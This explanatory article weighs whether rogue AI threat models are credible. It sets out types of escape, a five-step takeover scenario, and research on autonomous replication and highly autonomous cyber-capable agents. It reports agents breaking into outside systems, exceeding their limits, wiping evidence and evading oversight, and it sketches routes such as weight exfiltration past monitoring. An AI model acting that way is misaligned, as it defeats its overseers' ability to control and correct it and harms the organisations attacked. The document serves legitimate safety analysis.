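# Are rogue AI threat models credible? What researchers have analysed and what the evidence shows

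## What a rogue AI threat model claims

A rogue AI threat model describes how an AI system could act through computer networks against the wishes of the people who run it, escape their control and do serious harm. AI safety researchers have discussed such scenarios for years. The subject reached a wide public in the summer of 2026, when two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that AI systems under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Newcomers often ask whether experts have considered the idea, and whether expert attention means the danger is real. Those questions are hard to answer without first defining the scenario precisely, because "rogue AI" can mean anything from a hacked website to the end of human control.

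The working definition of a rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside what its operators authorised, whether or not it has aims of its own. The system does not need to be conscious, as Tom's Guide explained in *AI gone wild* (2026).

### The basic terms

The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where it means a description of who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. A bank's threat model might describe a thief who learns a clerk's password and can get in because the bank asks for nothing else. People can then check whether such thieves exist, whether the password would be enough, and whether requiring a second form of identification would stop them. A threat model describes a possible attack rather than predicting one, and a security team may write dozens of them for attacks that never happen.

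Most rogue AI scenarios concern AI agents. An agent is an AI model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many actions in a row without a person choosing each one. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Skill alone does not make a system likely to raise this concern. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* gives three examples of highly capable systems that nobody fears will go rogue: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; Tesla's self-driving software; and Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A likely reason is that each can take only a narrow range of actions. An agent with a command line can do almost anything a person at the same keyboard could.

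Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. If the agent deletes a test database there, the real database is unaffected.

An AI model is physically a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Companies that keep the weights of their best models on machines they control can monitor those models and switch them off. A developer gives up both abilities with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* states two common worries in its title. Open weights also complicate the idea of escape, because people have already put such a model on machines its developer doesn't control.

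In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, whereas a rogue AI does harm that nobody told it to do. A fully automated attack can still be misuse. The newsletter Interruptrr describes complex ransomware attacks that AI carried out from end to end, following a human's deliberate instructions throughout. It contrasts them with that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where nobody had told the agents to attack. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, also covers malicious use under a separate heading from malfunctions and loss of control.

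Under the definition used here, an agent counts as rogue if it pursues an authorised goal by unauthorised means. This is open to dispute. One commentator quoted in Scientific American said of the Hugging Face case, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this view, the agent cheated at a task rather than rebelled. The goal did come from the operators, but operators set limits as well as goals. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case in which agents exceeded such limits. Scientific American reported that the institute's agents took unsanctioned actions on the open internet while working on a cybersecurity challenge. Fortune (2026) adds that some of them created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. The challenge was authorised but those actions were not, so the case meets the definition.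 This does not show whether the agents had any lasting purpose of their own.

### Four types of rogue activity

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), AI safety writer Oliver Sourbut distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration from inside. He wanted to stop people from talking past each other. He argues that without such distinctions, the public may overreact to some things and take others too lightly.

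Breaking in means that an agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system. People have done this for as long as there have been networks, so the harm is familiar even when an AI causes it. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year but still calls it largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and fixing weaknesses. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The request led to what Axios called the country's first known autonomous AI hack. Axios' concern is that billions of agents may soon be running errands of this kind.

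An agent breaks out when it gets beyond its sandbox but still runs on its developer's machines. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI's agents left their test environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated a hack over several days. Agents that break out may reach distant computers, but the developer still owns the hardware they run on and can cut the power.

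*"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) examines Anthropic's disclosure about 141,006 test runs of its model Claude. In six of those runs, Claude reached the working systems of three real organisations. It did not have to break out, because a set-up mistake had left internet access open, although Claude had been told it had none. The objection to the word "rogue" is strongest in this case. A commentator in Fortune said the Anthropic agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", and an agent that believes its targets are not real has some excuse. But Miner notes that in one of the incidents Claude eventually recognised that a system was real and did not stop.

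Full escape means that an AI runs on hardware that its developer does not control and cannot switch off. For example, an AI could copy its weights to servers elsewhere and keep running there after the company shuts down the original. The events behind the 2026 headlines were break-outs and break-ins, although many readers picture full escape when a headline says that an AI has "escaped".

In infiltration from inside, an AI uses its access within an organisation against that organisation. For example, a company might use its own model to write software, and the model might start unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* treats this possibility as underrated. Redwood, which researches how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, uses the term "rogue deployment" for any copy of a model running without the safety measures.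 A rogue deployment can be internal, as in this example, or external, which includes full escape.

Sourbut concluded in October 2026 that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape and infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

### The scenario in five steps

The types sort events. The threat model that frightens people is a story in which several events follow one another, and it makes five claims:

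1. The AI gets beyond its bounds. It breaks out, breaks in, or uses access it already has for something its operators ruled out.
2. It has a reason to act against its operators' wishes. The reason may be a lasting aim, or it may be no more than a strong push to finish a task.
3. It can run without its developer. It needs its weights, suitable hardware and some way to pay for or seize that hardware.
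4. It can spread and resist shutdown, so that finding and removing one copy does not end the matter.
5. It can do serious harm with the position it has gained.

Researchers study the ability of an AI to get resources, copy itself, keep running and adjust to obstacles without human help, which they call autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). ARA covers much of what a rogue AI would need to run on its own and spread.

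The last claim needs a threshold. An incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a low one. It classified the AI intrusions of 2026 as an actual incident rather than just a hazard. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) explains that unauthorised access and attempts to cause harm are sufficient, even where defenders contained an attack before it did damage. An AI generated that explanation, so it is weak evidence of what the OECD's experts think. A much higher threshold is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions of it differ in which outcomes they include. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades it by level, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work and the harm reaches whole economies or national security.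 Most of the argument about rogue AI concerns outcomes between these two thresholds.

A chain of claims is less probable than any single claim in it. If, for illustration, each of the five claims had an 80 per cent chance of coming true once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five coming true would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). This is a good reason to distrust a scenario that merely sounds plausible at every step, but a poor one to dismiss the danger, because harm could also occur without the full chain.

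| Harm | Gets beyond its bounds | Reason to act against operators | Runs without its developer | Spreads and resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant hacks a website to finish an errand | Needed | A push to finish the task is enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| An AI quietly distorts the safety research it works on | Its ordinary access is enough | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
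| Unauthorised copies work inside the developer's data centre | Needed | Needed, unless a person starts them | Not needed | Must stay hidden, since staff can shut the site down |
| Copies run on outside hardware, beyond recall | Needed | Needed, unless a person steals the weights | Needed | Needed |

The same conduct that is a minor problem for a gym could endanger lives at a hospital, and the AI would not have to escape from anywhere to cause that harm.

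Redwood Research divides AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment, meaning a copy of the AI that runs without safety measures. In catastrophes without a rogue deployment, the safety measures are in place throughout but fail to catch what is happening. A catastrophe with one has two stages, in which something first goes wrong that lets a copy run without safety measures, and that copy then does the damage. Redwood considers the two-stage route more worrying. Gaining great wealth or power is hard even for a very able agent, so an AI under watch would have to take many suspicious actions, each of which gives its overseers a chance to notice. Starting an unwatched copy may take very few actions, and afterwards the overseers lose most of those chances.

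This argument is not based on measurement, and it assumes an AI that is not wildly more intelligent than people. Redwood lists exceptions, such as an AI that many people use as a companion slowly manipulating public opinion. But the argument explains why researchers worry so much about the early steps, which do little damage on their own. Redwood also sees a trade-off between the two kinds of rogue deployment. Copies running inside the company may be harder to prevent than theft of the weights, but they are easier to shut down because the company knows where its data centre is.

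A person can also start the chain. Redwood considers dishonest employees, outside hackers, the AI itself, and combinations of them. If a spy steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere, the claim about the AI's motives is no longer needed, but the other claims stay mostly the same.

### Four meanings of "credible"

When someone asks whether all this is credible, the word can carry at least four meanings.

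A scenario is coherent if its steps fit together without contradiction. It is technically possible if some existing or foreseeable system could carry out each step. Calling it likely is a claim about its probability, which means little without a stated period and population. In Anthropic's disclosure, for example, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A break-in was very improbable in any single run, but some occurred because there were so many runs.

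Finally, a scenario may be serious enough to prepare for, which depends on its probability, the size of the loss and the cost of the precaution. As a rough rule, a precaution is worth taking when it costs less than *p* × *L*, where *p* is how much it lowers the probability of the harm and *L* is the loss if the harm occurs. For example, removing a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing a billion dollars is worth up to a million dollars a year.

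Much of the public disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that policy circles often treat loss of control as speculation close to science fiction, which amounts to doubting that it is possible at all. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, written soon after powerful chatbots appeared, describes profound disagreement among AI scientists about the potential for a dangerous loss of control. It reports that some of them see the subject as a distraction, a view about priorities that is compatible with accepting that the scenario is possible. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities, a judgement about what deserves work that does not commit anyone to a probability.

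A scenario can be coherent, possible and worth preparing for, yet unlikely. One example is an AI that tries to copy its own weights out of the company's data centre. The scenario is coherent because weights are a file, and files can be copied elsewhere. Even if the theft is technically possible, it may be unlikely at a well-run company. The file is very large, and Redwood Research suggests that a simple limit on how much data may leave the data centre could make the theft easy to detect. The theft is still worth preparing for, because the limit is inexpensive and nobody can recall a copy once it has left. A manager who took "unlikely" to mean "not credible" and removed the limit would make the theft more likely.

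## What researchers have already analysed

People have worried about machines escaping human control for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed. Early discussions focused on the difficulty of controlling a machine much more intelligent than people. Since 2023, researchers have also listed the practical abilities a system would need to escape control, tested AI agents for them, and estimated when one system might have them all. Governments and AI developers have meanwhile included "loss of control" in reports, safety policies and laws.

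### From Turing to Bostrom

In his lecture *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) told a Manchester society that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) opens with this lecture as a forerunner of current fears.

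It is unclear how seriously Turing meant this. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly study, reads his remarks on intelligent machines as irony with a serious purpose and notes his interest in intellectuals who feared for their jobs. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), he mentioned loss of control only once, in a piece published after his death, and the machines in *Erewhon* never take over. The lecture is good evidence that the idea is old, but it does not analyse how a machine would take control, and in 1951 there was no network for a computer to escape into.

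According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

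An obvious safeguard, which AI safety writers call an AI box, is to keep the AI on a closed computer where it can only exchange messages with its keepers. In 2002 one of these writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, challenged the idea with a role-play in which he played the boxed AI and another person played a gatekeeper who could release it. The two exchanged only typed messages. Yudkowsky reported that his first two gatekeepers let him out, though both had expected to refuse. He never published the conversations, and a few games between volunteers cannot show how often a real operator would give in. But the role-play identified a weakness that better hardware would not fix, since an AI that can talk to its keepers can try to persuade them to release it.

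Developers now routinely give an AI a command line and a route to the internet, which few people in that debate expected. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) lists some route to the internet among the conditions shared by all the incidents it examined from that summer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence and values are independent, so a very capable system need not have good aims. He also argued that almost any final aim gives a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones: staying in operation, gaining resources, keeping its present goals and becoming more capable. In his best-known example, a system that has to manufacture paper clips will make fewer of them if someone switches it off, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown even without any hostility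 towards people. Bostrom discussed confining such a system to a "box" as one of several ways to limit it, and sketched a takeover in which the AI hides its plans until it is too strong to stop.

Bostrom was reasoning about a superintelligence that did not exist, so he had no experiments on such systems to draw on. Researchers have since begun to test whether real agents behave as he predicted.

### Bengio's argument

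Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, made the case for the rogue AI threat in 2023 through a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims. He defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. This is much stricter than a definition that would include an assistant that hacks a gym's website.

Bengio starts from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a machine could have human-level intelligence. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as people do would overtake them, because it could copy itself onto many machines, pool what the copies learned and read far more than any person. If both are true, people could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals. Bengio claims that such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed human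 well-being. It follows that people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew how to build a superintelligent one.

Bengio accepts that a rogue AI being possible does not mean one will arise, but he describes several ways it might happen. Someone who wants to kill large numbers of people might build one on purpose. An army or a company might give its AI more autonomy to get ahead of a rival, and the AI might then do harm while pursuing a subgoal nobody had thought about. Or an AI might learn to obtain its reward by cheating, and might then put protecting that reward above anything its makers had asked for. He compares this to a corporation that society asks to make profits within the law but that lobbies to change the law.

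The argument is useful because critics can see exactly which hypothesis to reject. It is weaker as a forecast, because it gives no date and does not explain how an AI would find or pay for hardware. If someone builds the AI in order to kill, the case begins as misuse, whatever the system does later. One premise is also out of date. Bengio wrote in 2023 that language models had little or no agency, though he thought people could turn them into systems that pursue goals. Developers have since done so on a large scale.

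### The first tests for autonomous replication

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, left superintelligence aside and asked what existing agents could do. The team worked mainly at METR, then called ARC Evals, and introduced the term ARA. A system is capable of it, by their definition, to the extent that it can do four things without help:

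- make money, by honest or criminal means;
- turn money or other resources into computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy has failed and try another.

Kinniment and colleagues left a model stealing its own weights off the list because someone else might leak or steal them, and they wanted a measure of danger that would still hold in that case. They worried that once a system can multiply outside human control, the limit of its abilities is hard to determine, because one would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over several years.

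The researchers built four simple agents, each combining a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude with a program that carried out the actions the model chose. They gave the agents 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file to setting up another language model on a rented server. In the most elaborate task, the agent had to trick a real student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up university login details.

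The researchers chose tasks they considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An agent capable of ARA should be able to complete most of them, so failing them is evidence that an agent is far from ARA, though passing them would not prove that it is close.

The agents completed their task in only nine of 48 runs, and all nine successes were on the four simplest tasks: finding the password, making a phone call, listing news headlines and looking up a fact on Wikipedia. In the phishing task, one agent researched the wrong person, made an unconvincing copy of a login page and then got stuck clicking the wrong part of a website. Another agent had to make sure that its own software would restart after a failure. It tried to test its work with a command that would have shut the agent down outside the simulation.

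These results are evidence only of the agents' ability, not of whether an AI would try any of this on its own. When a model refused an unethical task, a person rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the run continue. This happened ten times in the phishing run described above, or for about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. The standard instructions also told at least some of the agents that their ultimate goal was to gain and keep as many resources as possible.

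Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models. They also found that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless rather than to replicate. Their agents are now more than three years old, but other researchers have developed their method into more direct tests of whether an AI can copy itself.

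### A full threat model: highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In March 2026 a research team published a threat model that covers most of the steps from an AI's escape to the harm it causes. It deals with highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), the team's term for AI systems that can plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months, and keep themselves running, without continuous human oversight.

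To qualify, a system must match at least the third level on a five-level scale of attackers from the research institute RAND. An attacker at that level has about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. Sophisticated criminal gangs work at this level, including the one that attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021. Only states work at the two levels above. The team chose this threshold because it is roughly where attacks change from opportunistic break-ins to long campaigns with strategic effects.

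A HACCA would need skill at breaking into networks and also the ability to run an organisation. The HACCA report divides the organisational work into five core tactics:

1. Set up and maintain the hardware, network and software on which the agent runs.
2. Coordinate many copies of the agent and the tools they use.
3. Acquire computing power and money.
4. Avoid detection and shutdown.
5. Adapt to defences and improve its own abilities.

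The list overlaps with the ARA abilities, since both include money, computing power and adaptation. The main addition is that a HACCA has to keep going while security staff, cloud companies and the police try to stop it. This is a harder and more realistic test than the one Kinniment and colleagues considered, which was whether an agent could keep going at all.

An agent working for a government or a gang would not need every tactic, because its operators could supply the machines and restart it after a shutdown. An agent that had escaped its operators' control would need all five, as well as its own weights. The team suggests it might have the weights because its operators gave it access, because the model is open-weight, or because it broke into the system where its developer stores them. It would also have to find machines powerful enough to run on, which the team expects to be the most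 expensive part of the infrastructure and potentially the hardest to maintain.

### The 2028–2030 estimate

To guess when HACCAs might become feasible, the team used time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. The team assumed that a HACCA would need a horizon of one working month, or about 192 hours, and extended two existing trends until they reached that figure:

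| Type of task | Starting horizon | Time to double | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, measured by METR | 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Offensive cyber tasks, measured by the UK's AI Security Institute | 1 hour 20 minutes, about mid-2025 | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |

The calculation behind the dates is

*T* = *t*₀ + *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*₀),

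where *t*₀ is the starting date, *d* the doubling time, *h*₀ the starting horizon and *H* the horizon required. The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the two horizons.

The team calls the result a "suggestive sketch" rather than a precise forecast, and small changes to the assumptions move it considerably. If a HACCA needed a horizon of six months instead of one month, the range would shift to between 2030 and early 2032. The required reliability matters as much. The same model's software horizon was over six hours at 50 per cent reliability, but only 55 minutes at 80 per cent. Starting from 55 minutes, with the same doubling time, the formula gives mid-2030 instead of late 2028. An intruder who must not trip an alarm may need a success rate closer to 80 per cent. For work that an attacker can retry easily, such as looking for a weakness in software, even a low success rate could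 be enough.

The tasks behind both trends also leave out some of what a HACCA would do, such as staying hidden for months or coordinating many copies against an active defender. If a HACCA needs all its skills at once, it won't be possible until the slowest skill to develop is good enough. METR has found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, though they seem to be doubling at a similar rate.

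Later figures suggest an earlier software date, around June 2028. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to 192 takes four doublings, or 28 months at seven months each.

The team's March judgement that AI systems could not yet automate a sophisticated cyberattack from start to finish is also out of date. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which said an autonomous agent had driven the attack from end to end. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The attack suggests that AI systems are quickly gaining the skills to attack. It is much weaker evidence that they are gaining the organisational skills, because these agents did not have to rent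 machines, earn money or survive an attempt to switch off their hardware.

### How operators could lose control of a HACCA

Most of the HACCA report is about how governments and criminals might deliberately misuse such systems. It treats loss of control as a further, more speculative danger and describes three ways it could happen.

The agent might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its operators didn't intend. In the team's example, an agent built to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. Two other scenarios don't require anything wrong with the agent's own aims. An enemy might take the agent over, perhaps by feeding it false instructions, and turn it against its owners. Or many agents might interact in ways no one foresaw, as automated trading systems did in the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010.

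The team illustrates the danger with a fictional story set in 2029. American intelligence agencies are testing a HACCA in a sandbox and have given it its own weights so that it can practise making backups. It finds a flaw and gets into a wider classified network, and nobody notices for hours. After several weeks, the staff believe they have removed it. Months later, companies in several countries report attacks by an unknown group whose methods the intelligence analysts recognise. The story does not show the hardest step, getting from an isolated government network to the public internet, and the characters never learn how it happened.

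Older attack software offers firmer precedents for the general problem. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected thousands of computers within a day, about a tenth of all those then on the internet. Stuxnet, which attacked nuclear facilities in Iran, later turned up in several other countries. Both cases show that attackers can misjudge how far their software will spread. Neither program had aims of its own, so these cases are not evidence that software can decide to escape.

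The team considers loss of control unlikely with early HACCAs, mainly because escaping would not be enough. The agent would also have to pay for its own computing, or it would soon stop running. It would have to keep pursuing its own objectives, although an AI's objectives, unlike an ordinary virus's, may drift over time. And it would have to resist its former operators, who know how it works, may have built in a kill switch, and would have strong reason to use it.

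This reasoning is persuasive for the first systems that barely meet the definition, but less so as systems improve, because the obstacles are all matters of skill or resources. The team accepts this and warns that there may be little time between the first agent that can support itself and the first that is hard to shut down. It also describes a less dramatic outcome, in which escaped HACCAs become "roaches of the internet", a lasting nuisance that constant policing keeps under control. It groups possible defences into delaying, defending, detecting and disrupting, and admits that many of them are untested.

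### Loss of control in official documents

The most authoritative survey is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition's wording, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), was "no clear path to regaining control". The newer definition is strict, and the break-ins of 2026 fall well short of it because the companies could still stop the agents.

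The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three conditions that must all be met for loss of control to happen: an AI has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and its environment gives it the opportunity. The relevant capabilities include deceiving people, evading oversight, recognising when it is being tested, and replicating without help. The opportunity depends on how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. An agent that would be harmless in a sandbox might be dangerous if it were allowed to spend money and run code on a cloud service.

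In February 2026, the survey concluded that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would allow loss of control. Some of its evidence now looks out of date. It describes agents that reliably fail on longer tasks and often cannot adapt to unexpected obstacles, which is hard to reconcile with an attack lasting four and a half days. The survey also says that loss of control would require an AI to use several capabilities in sequence, over a long time and in the real world. That point has held up better, and none of the known incidents came close to using all of them.

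The experts behind the survey disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was. Some thought human extinction was plausible. Others thought catastrophe was implausible, either because AI would never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first.

By August 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's research priorities listed several warning signs to measure: autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown, and agents improving the software that supports them. The priorities also covered how often and why AI systems use abilities that undermine control, which tests of ability alone would not show. They included two ways humans could lose control without an AI escaping. People might deliberately release a highly autonomous AI, or AI systems might gradually gain so much economic and political influence that humans no longer have meaningful control.

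Leading developers have voluntarily adopted parts of the threat model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that some of them test for abilities that could help an AI "undermine human control", a phrase from Google DeepMind's safety policy. Anthropic adapted autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for its own testing. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic tests whether a model can make progress towards gathering resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human help. This version puts more weight on attacking than the original ARA did, and less on the routine work of staying online.

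Developers or evaluators who conclude that a model is safe enough tend to rely on one of two arguments, which miclchen distinguishes. An inability argument is that the model could not do the harm even if it tried. METR relied mainly on this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. A control argument is that safeguards would catch the model even if it had dangerous abilities. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 relies heavily on control. The shift from inability to control matters because inability arguments stop holding as models improve, and control arguments depend on how well the monitoring works.

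Lawmakers have used the phrase "loss of control" in at least three ways. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk, describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication, deception and power-seeking among its possible sources. California's SB 53 makes loss of control one of the critical safety incidents that large developers must report, but only when it causes death or bodily injury. A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is broader. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary, the bill would count an AI behaving contrary to human instruction as loss of control.

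The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control under the Senate bill, but it would not count in California, because it injured nobody. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* concludes that governments are asking officials to act without a workable shared definition. So a law's mention of "loss of control" is evidence that legislators took the subject seriously, but not that they had the same scenario in mind, or any detailed scenario.

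The Institute for Security and Technology has tried to make the risk measurable by borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of an approaching threat. In February 2026 it proposed seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals;
- manipulation of vulnerable people or of operators;
- deception;
- attempts to avoid shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
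- competently pursuing a goal that only resembled the right one in training;
- a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

The institute found examples of all seven in experiments, academic research or real use. Its warning levels depend on where such signs appear. At Level 1 they occur only in research. At Level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different deployments.

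In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rated that summer's incidents at Level 2 because they had reached real systems and all involved unauthorised acquisition of resources. The rating seems reasonable but depends on how one reads the scale. The description of Level 4 includes three or more indicators converging in a single case, and IST found three in the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. The description also includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, which were absent, and the published scale does not make clear whether a case must meet every condition. The scale still provides a useful shared vocabulary for incidents, but assigning a level requires judgement.

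### Which steps the documents cover

The table shows how fully each of the main documents covers the five steps of the rogue AI scenario. "Analysed" means the document examines how the step would work, "sketched" means it gives a short account or an example, and "named" means it only mentions the step.

| Document | Gets beyond its bounds | Reason to act against operators | Runs without its developer | Spreads and resists shutdown | Does serious harm |
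|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Analysed | Analysed | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched |
| Bengio | Not covered | Analysed | Not covered | Named | Sketched |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Left out on purpose | Left out on purpose | Tested in part | Tested in part, with no opponent | Named |
| HACCA report | Sketched | Sketched | Analysed | Analysed | Analysed mainly for attacks that people direct |
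| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Analysed | Analysed | Sketched | Sketched | Named |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Analysed | Analysed | Named | Sketched | Named |
| EU code of practice | Not covered | Named | Not covered | Named | Not covered |

Researchers have analysed serious harm the least. Bengio gives examples, such as an AI that designs a virus because people stand in the way of fixing the climate. Kinniment and colleagues mention ransomware, blackmail and weapons design in a few lines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes severity in its definition, so there is less need for it to explain how an AI that can't be brought back under control would cause a catastrophe. The HACCA report gives the most detailed account, describing how a cyberattack could accidentally set off a nuclear crisis, though in most of that account a government has launched the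 attack.

The next step is for the AI to run without its developer. Two specialist documents examine this closely, while the official ones say little about it beyond the copying of weights. The official documents hardly discuss whether an escaped AI could find suitable hardware and pay for it month after month, although the HACCA team doubts that early systems would stay rogue mainly because those systems might not be able to do this.

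## Whether expert attention makes a threat credible

Serious researchers have plainly considered rogue AI, and it is tempting to treat that as a reason to believe in it. Written out, the argument has two premises:

1. Serious researchers study the rogue AI scenario.
2. Serious researchers study only credible scenarios.

Therefore, the rogue AI scenario is credible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Researchers do study the scenario, but they have studied some parts much more closely than others.

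Expert attention alone does not show that a threat is likely. Researchers may study an unlikely danger because the loss would be enormous, because the public is frightened, or because they hope to rule it out. If "credible" only means "worth checking", it is nearly true by definition that researchers study only credible scenarios, and calling a threat credible because they study it tells us little. The argument seems strong only to someone who accepts the premise in that sense and then takes "credible" in the conclusion to mean "likely".

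### Two dangers that physicists dismissed

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic bomb might start runaway nuclear fusion in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he raised the worry with colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical work. They concluded that this would not happen. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasons in a 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test.

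The three physicists compared the rate at which very hot air gains energy from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with the rate at which it loses energy as its electrons give off radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. Where the physicists did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. The losses were still greater than the gains at every temperature.

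Even so, they worded their conclusion cautiously. They wrote in the abstract that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They also admitted that they lacked good experimental data and called for further work. In 1979 two other physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

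The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised a similar fear. In some theories with extra dimensions, its collisions could produce microscopic black holes, and critics asked whether one might swallow the Earth. Physics World reported that two critics filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop the machine from starting. CERN had already commissioned a safety study, published in 2003, and then commissioned another. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, explain that CERN's managers requested the 2003 study because people had asked about previous accelerators and would probably ask about this one, so the managers did not need to think the danger likely to have it studied.

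Ellis and colleagues argued that collisions like those in the LHC had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, often hit the Earth with more energy than an LHC collision releases. More than 3 × 10²² of these high-energy particles have struck the planet since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two largest detectors during the whole project. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC projects.

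However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast and might pass through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. Because those stars still exist, the team concluded that the LHC posed no conceivable threat. CERN (2008) told the press that any suggestion of a risk was "pure fiction".

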